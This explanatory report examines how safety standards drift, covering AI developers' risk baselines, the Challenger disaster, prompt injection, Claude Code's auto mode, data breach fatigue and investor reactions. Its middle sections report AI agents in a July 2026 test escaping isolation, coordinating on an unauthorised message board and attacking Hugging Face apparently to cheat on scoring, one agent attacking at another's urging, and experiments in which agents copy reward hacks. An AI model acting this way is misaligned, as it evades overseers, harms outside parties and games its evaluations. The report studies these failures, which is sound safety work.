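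On the same evaluation, a developer that adopted every best practice found among its peers would score 52 percent, while actual scores range from 8 to 35 percent. This suggests that, as with air pollution, matching the best existing practice would improve most of the industry considerably but still leave it well short of the full standard. Anthropic's commitment to match competitors' better safeguards where this is affordable is a good step, but it covers only one company and has no deadline.

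Copying the Clean Air Act's formula for AI would be difficult. Twelve percent of the thirteen organisations with a safety framework is between one and two companies. For categories with fewer than 30 sources, the Act uses the best five instead, but five companies would make up a large part of the AI frontier. A bigger obstacle is that there is no common unit for how well AI safeguards work, whereas the EPA can measure grams of a pollutant at every plant. Developers also keep many details of their safeguards secret.

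A fixed baseline would be easier to adopt. Alaga and Chen's 2025 workshop paper, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (also titled *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*), examines what happens if developers move from a baseline without modern AI to one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Each new model may then look acceptably safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues add that the total risk can rise undetected, creating a false sense of safety.

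Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Developers could start specifying their baseline immediately. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic already used a fixed 2023 baseline in mid-2025 for its initial assessment of a model's risk before safeguards. A developer could also compare a model with both last year's risk and a fixed baseline, reporting, for example, that it adds 5 percent to last year's risk but doubles the risk of 2023.

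Preparing to reduce the total is harder because someone has to decide what level is unacceptable and notice when the industry is approaching it. No single developer can see the total, and each can truthfully report that its latest model added little.

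## How do known security weaknesses in AI systems come to be accepted?

Organisations tend to accept a known weakness when nothing terrible has happened yet and fixing it would take time or money. Investigators documented this in detail at NASA. AI companies work under several of the same conditions. However, the evidence that their standards have slipped in this way is weaker, and OpenAI tightened its controls after its models attacked another company in July 2026.

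### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights showed damage, both responded by raising the amount of damage they considered "acceptable".

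A 1977 test showed that the joint in the shuttle's booster rockets opened under pressure instead of closing. In January 1979 NASA engineers called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable", but the shuttle began flying in 1981 with the same type of joint. On the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring, the worst damage ever found in that kind of joint on a recovered booster. Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. In 1982 NASA managers accepted that the second ring, meant as a backup, would not work once the rocket reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Instead of grounding the shuttle, NASA waived its requirements for the rings, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

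The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety rule, no disaster follows, and the departure comes to count as normal. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how space shuttle engineers stopped treating damage as a warning. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that they thought it unlikely to happen again. Eventually damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers' repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty, seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

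Each review also relied on the conclusions of earlier ones, as in the chains of comparisons used for medical devices.

The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew before the disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. With 95 percent confidence, such a run rules out only risks above about 12 percent per flight.

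Vaughan does not think NASA's managers were reckless. They always stopped flights for a problem that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but they kept to the schedule when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to tolerate it. Staff who had followed every rule also believed they had done everything possible for safety.

The Presidential Commission wrote more bluntly that NASA and Thiokol took growing risks apparently "because they got away with it the last time". The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the managers were at fault, NASA could replace them, and it did transfer or retire those responsible. But in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating damage from falling foam as an acceptable risk. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia investigation, concludes that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes.

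### Four mechanisms

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to the same drift. It compares Challenger with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and describes four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Example from an older industry | Suggested counterpart in AI |
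|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA was behind schedule, so engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Developers race one another, and the US races China |
| False assurance from past success | Each safe flight with damaged rings made the next approval easier | Good test scores and releases without a disaster count as proof of safety |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators handled small faults informally, so the information never reached people who could act on it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach those who decide on releases |
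| Weakened oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the regulator | Developers write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

Structural secrecy can occur without anyone hiding anything. According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew the rings had been damaged, but senior managers depended on the project teams to tell them how serious the damage was. The Presidential Commission found that the people who approved the launch didn't know about the recent problems with the rings, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed launching in the cold. The Commission also noted that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference about the cold the night before the launch.

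The evidence that AI has these mechanisms is stronger for some than for others. Production pressure is well documented, and developers themselves complain about it. Developers do mostly judge their own safety, but outside oversight was never strong, so "weakened" doesn't describe it well, and California and the EU have recently added some. The evidence for structural secrecy is mostly public statements by researchers who resigned. These are informative, but people who resign in protest are not typical of staff.

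A bigger problem is that all three historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which rarely happens unless something has gone badly wrong. A study of these three cases would look the same whether three or 300 of every 1,000 organisations that drifted in this way had disasters. Barkett and colleagues accept this, writing that the cases establish how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure".

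A review of 33 studies found such drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The drift therefore looks common, but the rarity of catastrophes in those industries suggests that most of it does not end in one. That would be little reassurance if a single AI failure could be far worse than a plane crash.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell normalisation from ordinary learning while it is happening. They expect a company that is learning to change its rules when it gets new information about safety, and one that is normalising a danger to loosen them in response to competitors. AI developers have a mixed record on this test. OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy were both largely about competitors, though Anthropic also cited what it had learned from ambiguous safety tests. OpenAI's tighter controls in the summer of 2026 followed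 an incident and new evidence of what its models could do.

### A weakness that may be permanent

Companies that use AI models face a similar choice about prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read, such as an email or a web page. The danger grows with what the model is allowed to do. A chatbot that only summarises emails might produce a bad summary, but an agent that can also send emails and delete files could do serious damage by following a stranger's instructions.

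The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares it with an older attack on databases. Programmers can prevent the database attack by strictly separating instructions from data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train it to ignore suspicious instructions, but this only makes an attack less likely.

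David C therefore advises companies to limit what a model can do, using ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not be a good use of a language model.

Frequent failures can raise security standards rather than lower them, as happened with SQL injection, an attack on databases. David C recounts that few websites had protected themselves when these attacks peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches then led to safer default settings, and the attack is now rare. But programmers had a reliable fix for SQL injection, and they may never have one for prompt injection.

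Security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let AI agents take consequential actions based on text that nobody has checked. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the companies become less careful or drop human review, and temporary shortcuts become normal practice. They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Rehberger points out that vendors sell agents while warning customers that the same agents might compromise their computers.

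The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on the essay of the same name, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused headline-grabbing economic harm. He predicted that coding agents, which write and run software, would have their own Challenger disaster in 2026.

Rehberger's account is plausible, but the examples show only that companies tolerate the risk, and drift would mean that they tolerate more of it than they used to. A company could instead have decided at the start that a useful agent was worth some danger, though that may have been a bad decision. To show drift, researchers would need records of what the same companies let their agents do over time, and evidence that the companies removed checks because nothing had gone wrong.

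### Better protection, and more trust

Anthropic claimed great progress in August 2026, when it was making "auto mode" the default in most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, an automated check decides whether the agent may take an action, instead of the user. Willison reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test three recent Anthropic models in this mode, and that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded.

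If the attempts were independent, this result would rule out a success rate above about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if repeating a scenario adds little information, the limit is nearer 4 percent. Real attackers can also look for methods that the testers never tried. Later that month, Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that reportedly worked 80 percent of the time. The attack would harm the user even though, as a reader pointed out and Willison agreed, it was not strictly prompt injection, because the model had not followed planted instructions.

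Anthropic also compared auto mode with human review. It recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused the command. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of these commands.

People who approve one harmless request after another seem to stop reading them, as NASA's engineers stopped seeing danger in damage that kept recurring. Replacing tired reviewers with a better check, such as auto mode, is therefore an improvement, but judging the check against those reviewers is a relative standard with a very weak baseline. Out of 100 dangerous commands, the human testers would let through about 86 and auto mode 11. If companies then gave their agents eight times as many chances to do damage, they would lose the whole benefit.

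It is unclear whether they will respond in that way. According to Willison, Anthropic staff said that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. Rehberger and Willison both recommend isolating agents from anything valuable, so that a successful attack does little harm. Companies that do this are managing a known risk, much as the NCSC advises, while those that rely on the test results alone are closer to what Rehberger describes.

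Other vendors also sell products with known weaknesses. Willison wrote in July 2026 that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a prompt injection problem in its Word assistant, but that no available protection covered the full class of attack. Microsoft did not withdraw the assistant in the meantime, presumably because it judged the product worth the risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the clearest test so far of how an AI developer treats warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems.

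METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

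OpenAI had several warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI discloses that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The company's technical report details what followed. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board and probing the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was "not required". On July 5, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, responders found that the agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI shut down that service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet.

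This resembles the shuttle programme in some ways. OpenAI fixed the part that had failed and carried on, without establishing why its agents kept trying to escape. Information also failed to reach the right people, since OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

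But the whole sequence took about six weeks, whereas NASA flew with damaged rings for more than four years. Six weeks may be too short for a new norm to form, so the staff who let the test continue may have just misread an unfamiliar problem. METR's investigators cannot say which explanation is right, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover checking the company's account of its own response.

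OpenAI's later response looks much more like correction. NASA did not ground the shuttle over the damaged rings until people had died, whereas OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19 after an internal alert, a day before it found that its agents were linked to the attack on Hugging Face. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused other training and set clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

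Outside pressure may have helped. Within days, executives at other companies were demanding an explanation, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report, which it published on August 26. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and whether developers' planned fixes address them.

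Other people worried that the industry would dismiss the incident. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

One government body was slow to react. On July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, the UK's AI Security Institute began a cyber test in which it deliberately switched off the models' safety filters and gave the agents internet access. Willison reports that the institute later found 19 cases of unauthorised activity on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. The institute knew of no harm from these cases and published an account of them. Because it exists to study such dangers, ignorance probably doesn't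 explain its slow reaction.

NASA's history is also a reason to wait before calling OpenAI's response a success. After Challenger, NASA reviewed its whole list of critical parts, changed its launch reviews and created a new safety office. But it did not give that office the direct authority the Presidential Commission had demanded, and local safety teams still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Vaughan describes how budget and political decisions undid other improvements. OpenAI's new rules will be harder to keep when they delay an important model after a year in which nothing has gone wrong.

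### Cheating among AI agents

AI agents can also pick up rule-breaking from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using one small OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests. One test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade cheating, for example by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

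When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work, in which any code that passed the tests was automatically labeled "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in the main model and from 9 to 86 percent in an older one.

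Agents copied a cheat much more often when it was labelled as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated. This suggests that the record both made cheating look permitted and showed agents a method that worked. Warnings from honest agents helped much more before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if it was marked as accepted.

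Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

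The cheating did not always spread. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

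The Hugging Face incident suggests that the problem also occurs outside experiments. OpenAI describes an agent that doubted whether it should attack an outside company's systems, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Some other agents refused to take part.

These experiments had no human participants, so they are poor evidence about how organisations behave. Vaid cites research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had. But language models learn from human writing and readily copy examples they are shown, so they could behave like people here for different reasons. An agent also has no career or reputation among colleagues to protect.

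Another difference is that the agents broke an explicit rule within minutes of seeing someone else do it, whereas NASA's engineers spent years examining the damage, followed their procedures and sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe. An experiment closer to NASA's case would give people a safety limit, let them exceed it slightly without harm, and measure whether they later raised the limit themselves.

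## Do frequent data breaches change what people and investors accept?

Frequent data breaches leave many people feeling unable to protect themselves, but nobody seems to have shown that people now expect less security from companies. Share prices fell less after breaches in the 2000s than after those in the late 1990s, but investors may have had better reasons for this than fatigue.

### How common are breaches?

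The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims of identity theft, counted 3,322 data compromises in the United States in 2025, the most it had ever recorded. That was 5 percent more than in 2024 and 79 percent more than five years earlier, according to its *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026). A "compromise" can be a breach, an accidental exposure or a leak of data stolen earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breaches Hit Record High but Victim Numbers Decline*.

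The number of notices sent to victims has moved differently, falling from 1.37 billion in 2024 to about 279 million in 2025, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's annual report. The center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace for Record* (2026) revises the 2025 total to 297.5 million and reports 471 million for the first half of 2026. A single breach, at the education platform Canvas, accounts for an estimated 275 million of those, and some of its victims may live outside the United States. Without Canvas, the total would be 196 million. The yearly number of notices depends mostly on whether anyone breached a giant database, so the number of compromises is a better guide to how routine breaches have become.

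Both numbers depend on what companies disclose. Checkbook's *Don’t Ignore All Those Data Breach Notices Companies Send You* (2026) calls the count of compromises conservative because companies do not have to disclose some types of breach. Methods of counting also differ. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) lists 4,080 separate breaches for the same year, affecting at least 375 million people. But more than half of those people were victims of a February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that took 20 months to finish reporting the number affected.

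Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, the most in any edition. Almost a hundred organisations contribute cases, and Verizon does not claim that the sample represents all breaches. A larger total could mean that more breaches occurred or that contributors submitted more of them.

Verizon also reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of critical software vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. This drop does not prove that anyone has decided to accept a lower standard, because the typical organisation also had 50 percent more of these vulnerabilities to fix. An organisation that fixed 38 out of 100 one year and 39 out of 150 the next would show the same drop despite fixing one more.

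### Three meanings of breach fatigue

People use "breach fatigue" to mean less concern, less action or a lower standard. Someone who has received five breach notices may stop worrying about them, or she may worry as much as ever but stop changing her passwords. Or she may come to believe that a company that loses its customers' data has done nothing wrong. She has accepted insecurity only in the last case, but most studies measure one of the other two.

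A reaction that fades is also different from fatigue, which would mean that people react less strongly to later breaches than to earlier ones. A customer who is angry in April and calm by October has got over one breach, but she may be just as angry about the next. To detect fatigue, researchers have to compare people's reactions to earlier and later breaches, or compare people who have been through different numbers of them.

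### Do people become less concerned?

In *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026) compared Facebook users whose data had been taken with users whose data had not. In March 2018, newspapers reported that a quiz app had harvested data on 87 million users for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook then told each user whether the app had taken their data. Schlackl and colleagues surveyed 380 US users just before these notices went out and again about two weeks later. Of these users, 104 turned out to be victims and 276 did not.

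The victims reacted more strongly on five of six measures, but the effects were small to medium, from 0.14 to 0.36 standard deviations. Part of the difference arose because the other users calmed down. Their feelings of violation fell by 11 percent between the two surveys, while the victims' barely changed. Six months later, among the 183 people who answered a third survey, the researchers found no reliable difference between victims and others.

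The next table splits the victims by whether they had already experienced a data breach. Each figure is the extra change among victims, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Reaction | No earlier breach | Earlier breach |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Facebook broke its obligations | +0.46 | +0.73 |
| Feelings of violation | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Trust in Facebook | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Sense of belonging on Facebook | −0.41 | −0.30 |
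| Intention to keep using Facebook | −0.30 | −0.17 |

For the first three reactions, the numbers on the right are further from zero. They should be closer to zero if earlier breaches had dulled people's feelings. Schlackl and colleagues conclude that fatigue did not weaken people's attitudes. But only first-time victims became significantly less willing to stay on Facebook, so they also conclude that people with an earlier breach may have resigned themselves to staying.

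The sample is too small to give either conclusion much support. The two groups differ by 0.13 points in their intention to stay, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.23 points. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, or hide moderate fatigue in the other rows. The data Cambridge Analytica obtained were also less sensitive than bank details or medical records.

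Other surveys find plenty of concern among people who receive many breach notices. The Identity Theft Resource Center surveyed 1,040 consumers for its 2025 report. Eighty percent had received a breach notice in the past 12 months, and nearly 40 percent had received three to five. Sixty percent reported anxiety and 59 percent frustration. These figures suggest that people still care, though concern may have been even higher before notices became so common.

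### Do people do less?

Most people keep doing business with a company after it loses their data. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 RAND survey of 2,038 US adults. Of those surveyed, 26 percent recalled a breach notice from the past year. Among people who had ever received one, only 11 percent stopped dealing with the company, and 77 percent were highly satisfied with how it had responded.

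That last figure reflects how people rated the company's response to the breach, such as how it notified them or whether it offered help. It does not show that they accepted breaches. These customers stayed, but they still expected the company to prevent breaches. When Ablon and colleagues asked what response would satisfy people most, the most popular answer, at 68 percent, was for the company to make sure a similar breach could not happen again. Simply apologising was among the least popular.

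People who remembered receiving a breach notice did more in response than earlier studies had suggested. Sixty-two percent accepted an offer of free credit monitoring, compared with 10 to 29 percent in previous estimates. These findings rely on memory, and people who remember a notice may be those who took it most seriously.

Mayer, Zou and colleagues, in *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, looked up 413 people's email addresses in a database of known breaches and showed each person up to three that had exposed their data. Participants had not known about 74 percent of the breaches they saw. People can't become fatigued by breaches they don't know about, so ignorance explains much of the inaction that others might attribute to fatigue.

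Even after learning of a breach, people often failed to act. Mayer and colleagues questioned 108 of the participants again about six months later. Some had not cared enough to do what they had intended, some had forgotten, some felt resigned, and others thought it was not worth it. This last reason can be sensible. If a breach creates a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000, the expected loss is $1, which is too little to justify spending an afternoon changing passwords.

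The Identity Theft Resource Center found a similar mix of motives among people who ignored their notices. According to NetSec.news' *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025*, 48 percent cited fatigue, 46 percent helplessness, 42 percent a belief that the breach was not serious, and 36 percent a suspicion that the notice was a scam. People could evidently give several reasons, so the survey does not show how many would have acted if they had received fewer notices.

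Breach notices have become less informative. In 2020 nearly every breached organisation explained how the attack had happened, but only 30 percent of notices did so in 2025 and 24 percent in the first half of 2026. Customers have little basis for blaming a company if they don't know whether it left a database open or suffered an attack that nobody could have stopped. They may react mildly because they lack this information rather than because their standards have fallen.

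Researchers who track people's behaviour instead of asking about it do find reactions to breaches. Schlackl and colleagues reviewed studies in which, after a breach, a retailer's customers spent less, users of the affair website Ashley Madison sent fewer messages and deleted photos, and users of the food-delivery company Zomato switched from digital payments to cash. Most of these changes were short-lived. None of the three studies followed the same people through a series of breaches, so they could not test for fatigue.

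Little recent work directly studies breach fatigue. *The Silent Epidemic* (Bryant, 2025), a dissertation on which people are most prone to it, begins with a survey of 99 US adults, a sample so small that even a simple percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Why resignation is not approval

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed 40 computer users about online security, and more than half expressed weariness although nobody had asked about it. NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes people who felt they had lost control and so avoided decisions or took the easiest option. They were mostly tired of passwords and warnings rather than breaches, but some asked how they could hope to protect their data when large organisations so often failed to.

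In *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, Choi, Park and Jung (2018) surveyed 324 internet users in South Korea about privacy fatigue, which they defined as a mixture of emotional exhaustion and cynicism. They found that fatigue had a stronger effect on how people protected their privacy than concern about privacy did, so a worried person may still do very little. The survey was cross-sectional, as the 2023 review *Online Privacy Fatigue* notes. Because it questioned people only once, it cannot establish whether breaches cause fatigue or whether people who are already cynical give less attention to their privacy.

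In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you while feeling unable to. People who feel this way have therefore not agreed to anything. In a 2015 survey by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 58 percent of US adults both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this resignation, for example by filling privacy policies with jargon.

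A commuter who takes a late train every day because there is no other line has not approved of the delays. Someone would have to offer her a punctual train at the same price to find out whether she minds them. Switching would show that she had only been resigned to the delays, though she may not care about them if she stays.

In an experiment by Schlackl and colleagues, 653 people read that an invented social network had suffered a breach that exposed their data. Half also read that most of their friends used only this network, which made it harder to leave, while the other half read that their friends used several. The first group was more willing to stay, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and reported more trust in the network, but also more inner conflict and discomfort.

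Their higher trust may have been a way of making peace with a choice they could not avoid, as Schlackl and colleagues believe, or they may have liked a network full of friends. The study did not measure their trust before the imaginary breach. In either case, the number of customers who stay is a poor measure of how many find a company's security acceptable, and it gets worse the harder it is for them to leave.

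Resignation can still indirectly lower standards in practice, even if most people's idea of a decent standard stays the same. If customers never leave, a company has less reason to spend money on security, even if they are all unhappy. Legislators who hear few complaints may conclude that the public is content, and in some legal tests judges ask what security people can reasonably expect.

### Does repetition make wrongdoing seem less wrong?

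Experiments on moral judgement come closer to measuring people's standards. *The moral repetition effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people. Participants read short descriptions of misconduct, including real and invented cases of business wrongdoing, and later rated them alongside new ones. They rated the misconduct they had already read about as less unethical and less deserving of punishment.

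The effect seems to occur because a familiar description provokes less emotion. It disappeared when Effron told participants to judge by reason rather than feeling. This is encouraging for courts and regulators, who are supposed to judge by reason and have written rules to help them.

In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested whether the effect holds outside the laboratory by sending headlines about corporate misconduct to the phones of 607 US adults over 15 days. At the end, participants rated the misconduct in those headlines as less unethical than misconduct they had not seen before, and their judgments generally became more lenient with more repetitions. Participants also found the repeated headlines more believable, so people may become surer that a company did something wrong while minding it less.

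These experiments repeated the same description of misconduct, whereas breach notices concern different companies and different data. The result therefore applies best to a single famous breach that stays in the news for weeks. Effron also tested whether repetition works by making misconduct seem common, which would be more relevant to widespread insecurity, but found only mixed support.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that when something becomes rare, people start to count more things as examples of it. Participants saw hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, they began to call some purple dots blue. Likewise, when threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became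 rare, they rejected harmless ones. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to be consistent, did not stop it.

When Levari and colleagues instead made blue dots more common, people became stricter about what they called blue. Data breaches have also become more common, so by analogy, someone who hears of a breach every week might stop counting minor ones as breaches. But how people judge coloured dots over a few minutes is weak evidence of how they judge companies over several years.

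Lyu, Levari and colleagues later reported in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) that the effect reverses when people learn after each answer whether they were right. People given this feedback became less likely to identify the rare items, as airport screeners can miss weapons because they almost never see one. Levari (2022) then found that the original effect can be explained by people judging each item against the range of recent ones, and that it can be eliminated. A fixed written definition, with regular correction, may therefore protect a safety standard from this kind of drift.

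The best evidence on how people adjust over years comes from research on weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed about two billion Twitter posts. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season. But the extra posts faded if the same temperatures kept returning, and people seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of the past two to eight years.

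The researchers also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures continued to make posts more negative even after people had stopped remarking on the weather, so people still minded it. If data breaches are similar, a fall in news coverage or online outrage would be poor evidence that the public has accepted them.

### Do investors care less than they used to?

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. Researchers use the share's past relationship with the market to predict its return over the few days around the announcement, and subtract this prediction from the actual return. If a share falls 7 percent when the market's movement predicts a 2 percent fall, the "abnormal return" is minus 5 percent.

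Two studies from 2011 found that the stock market's reaction to security breaches had weakened. *The impact of information security breaches*, by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, compared breaches before and after the September 11, 2001 attacks and found a significantly smaller effect on share prices in the later period. *The impact of information security events on the stock value of firms*, by Yayla and Hu, found the same pattern and suggested that investors may have become less sensitive to such events.

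By the 2010s, investors typically reacted very little to a breach. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found that, apart from a few catastrophic breaches, the average abnormal loss was less than 0.3 percent, or less than $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. It also found that breached companies later performed about as well as similar companies that had not disclosed a breach.

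Investors still react to some breaches. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) found significant shareholder losses when attackers took personal financial information, and no significant reaction when they did not. The losses were much larger than the companies' direct costs, which suggests that investors expected lasting damage to reputation. Facebook's shares fell 7 percent the day after the Cambridge Analytica story, and the US Federal Trade Commission later fined the company $5 billion.

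Investors may react less to breaches on average because they have learned which ones cost money. The pattern that Kamiya and colleagues found fits this explanation better than fatigue. If fatigue were the main cause, investors should also react less to expensive breaches. In the 1990s nobody knew what a breach would do to a company. After watching many companies recover, investors could reasonably expect the next one to recover too.

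The mix of disclosed breaches has changed as well. California's notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and by 2016, 47 states had similar laws. Companies then had to disclose many breaches they might once have kept quiet, including minor ones. Adding minor breaches to a sample lowers the average reaction even if investors respond to each kind as before. Suppose serious breaches reduce a company's value by 2 percent and minor ones have no effect. If serious breaches go from half of the sample to a tenth, the average loss falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

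Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, found that share prices fell by about 0.7 percent when companies disclosed an attack themselves, but by about 3.6 percent when outsiders discovered one that the company had withheld. Companies seem to have hidden the worse attacks, and investors may also have punished the concealment. A sample made up mostly of voluntary disclosures will therefore understate investors' concern about breaches.

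### Who bears the cost?

Investors may also react weakly because other people bear much of the loss. *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) analysed a dataset of about 12,000 incidents. The typical incident cost the company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives a far higher figure, a worldwide average of $4.44 million. Costs may have risen since Romanosky's study, but much of the difference arises because IBM reports an average, which a few enormous breaches pull up, while Romanosky reports a typical cost. If nine breaches cost $200,000 each and a tenth costs $40 million, the typical cost is $200,000 and the average is $4.18 million. IBM also studies selected organisations, which may not resemble those in Romanosky's data.

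The median ransom payment fell to $139,875 in Verizon's 2026 report, from $150,000 the year before, and 69 percent of ransomware victims did not pay. Ransoms are only one part of the cost, and insurers' claims records provide another check on what companies lose.

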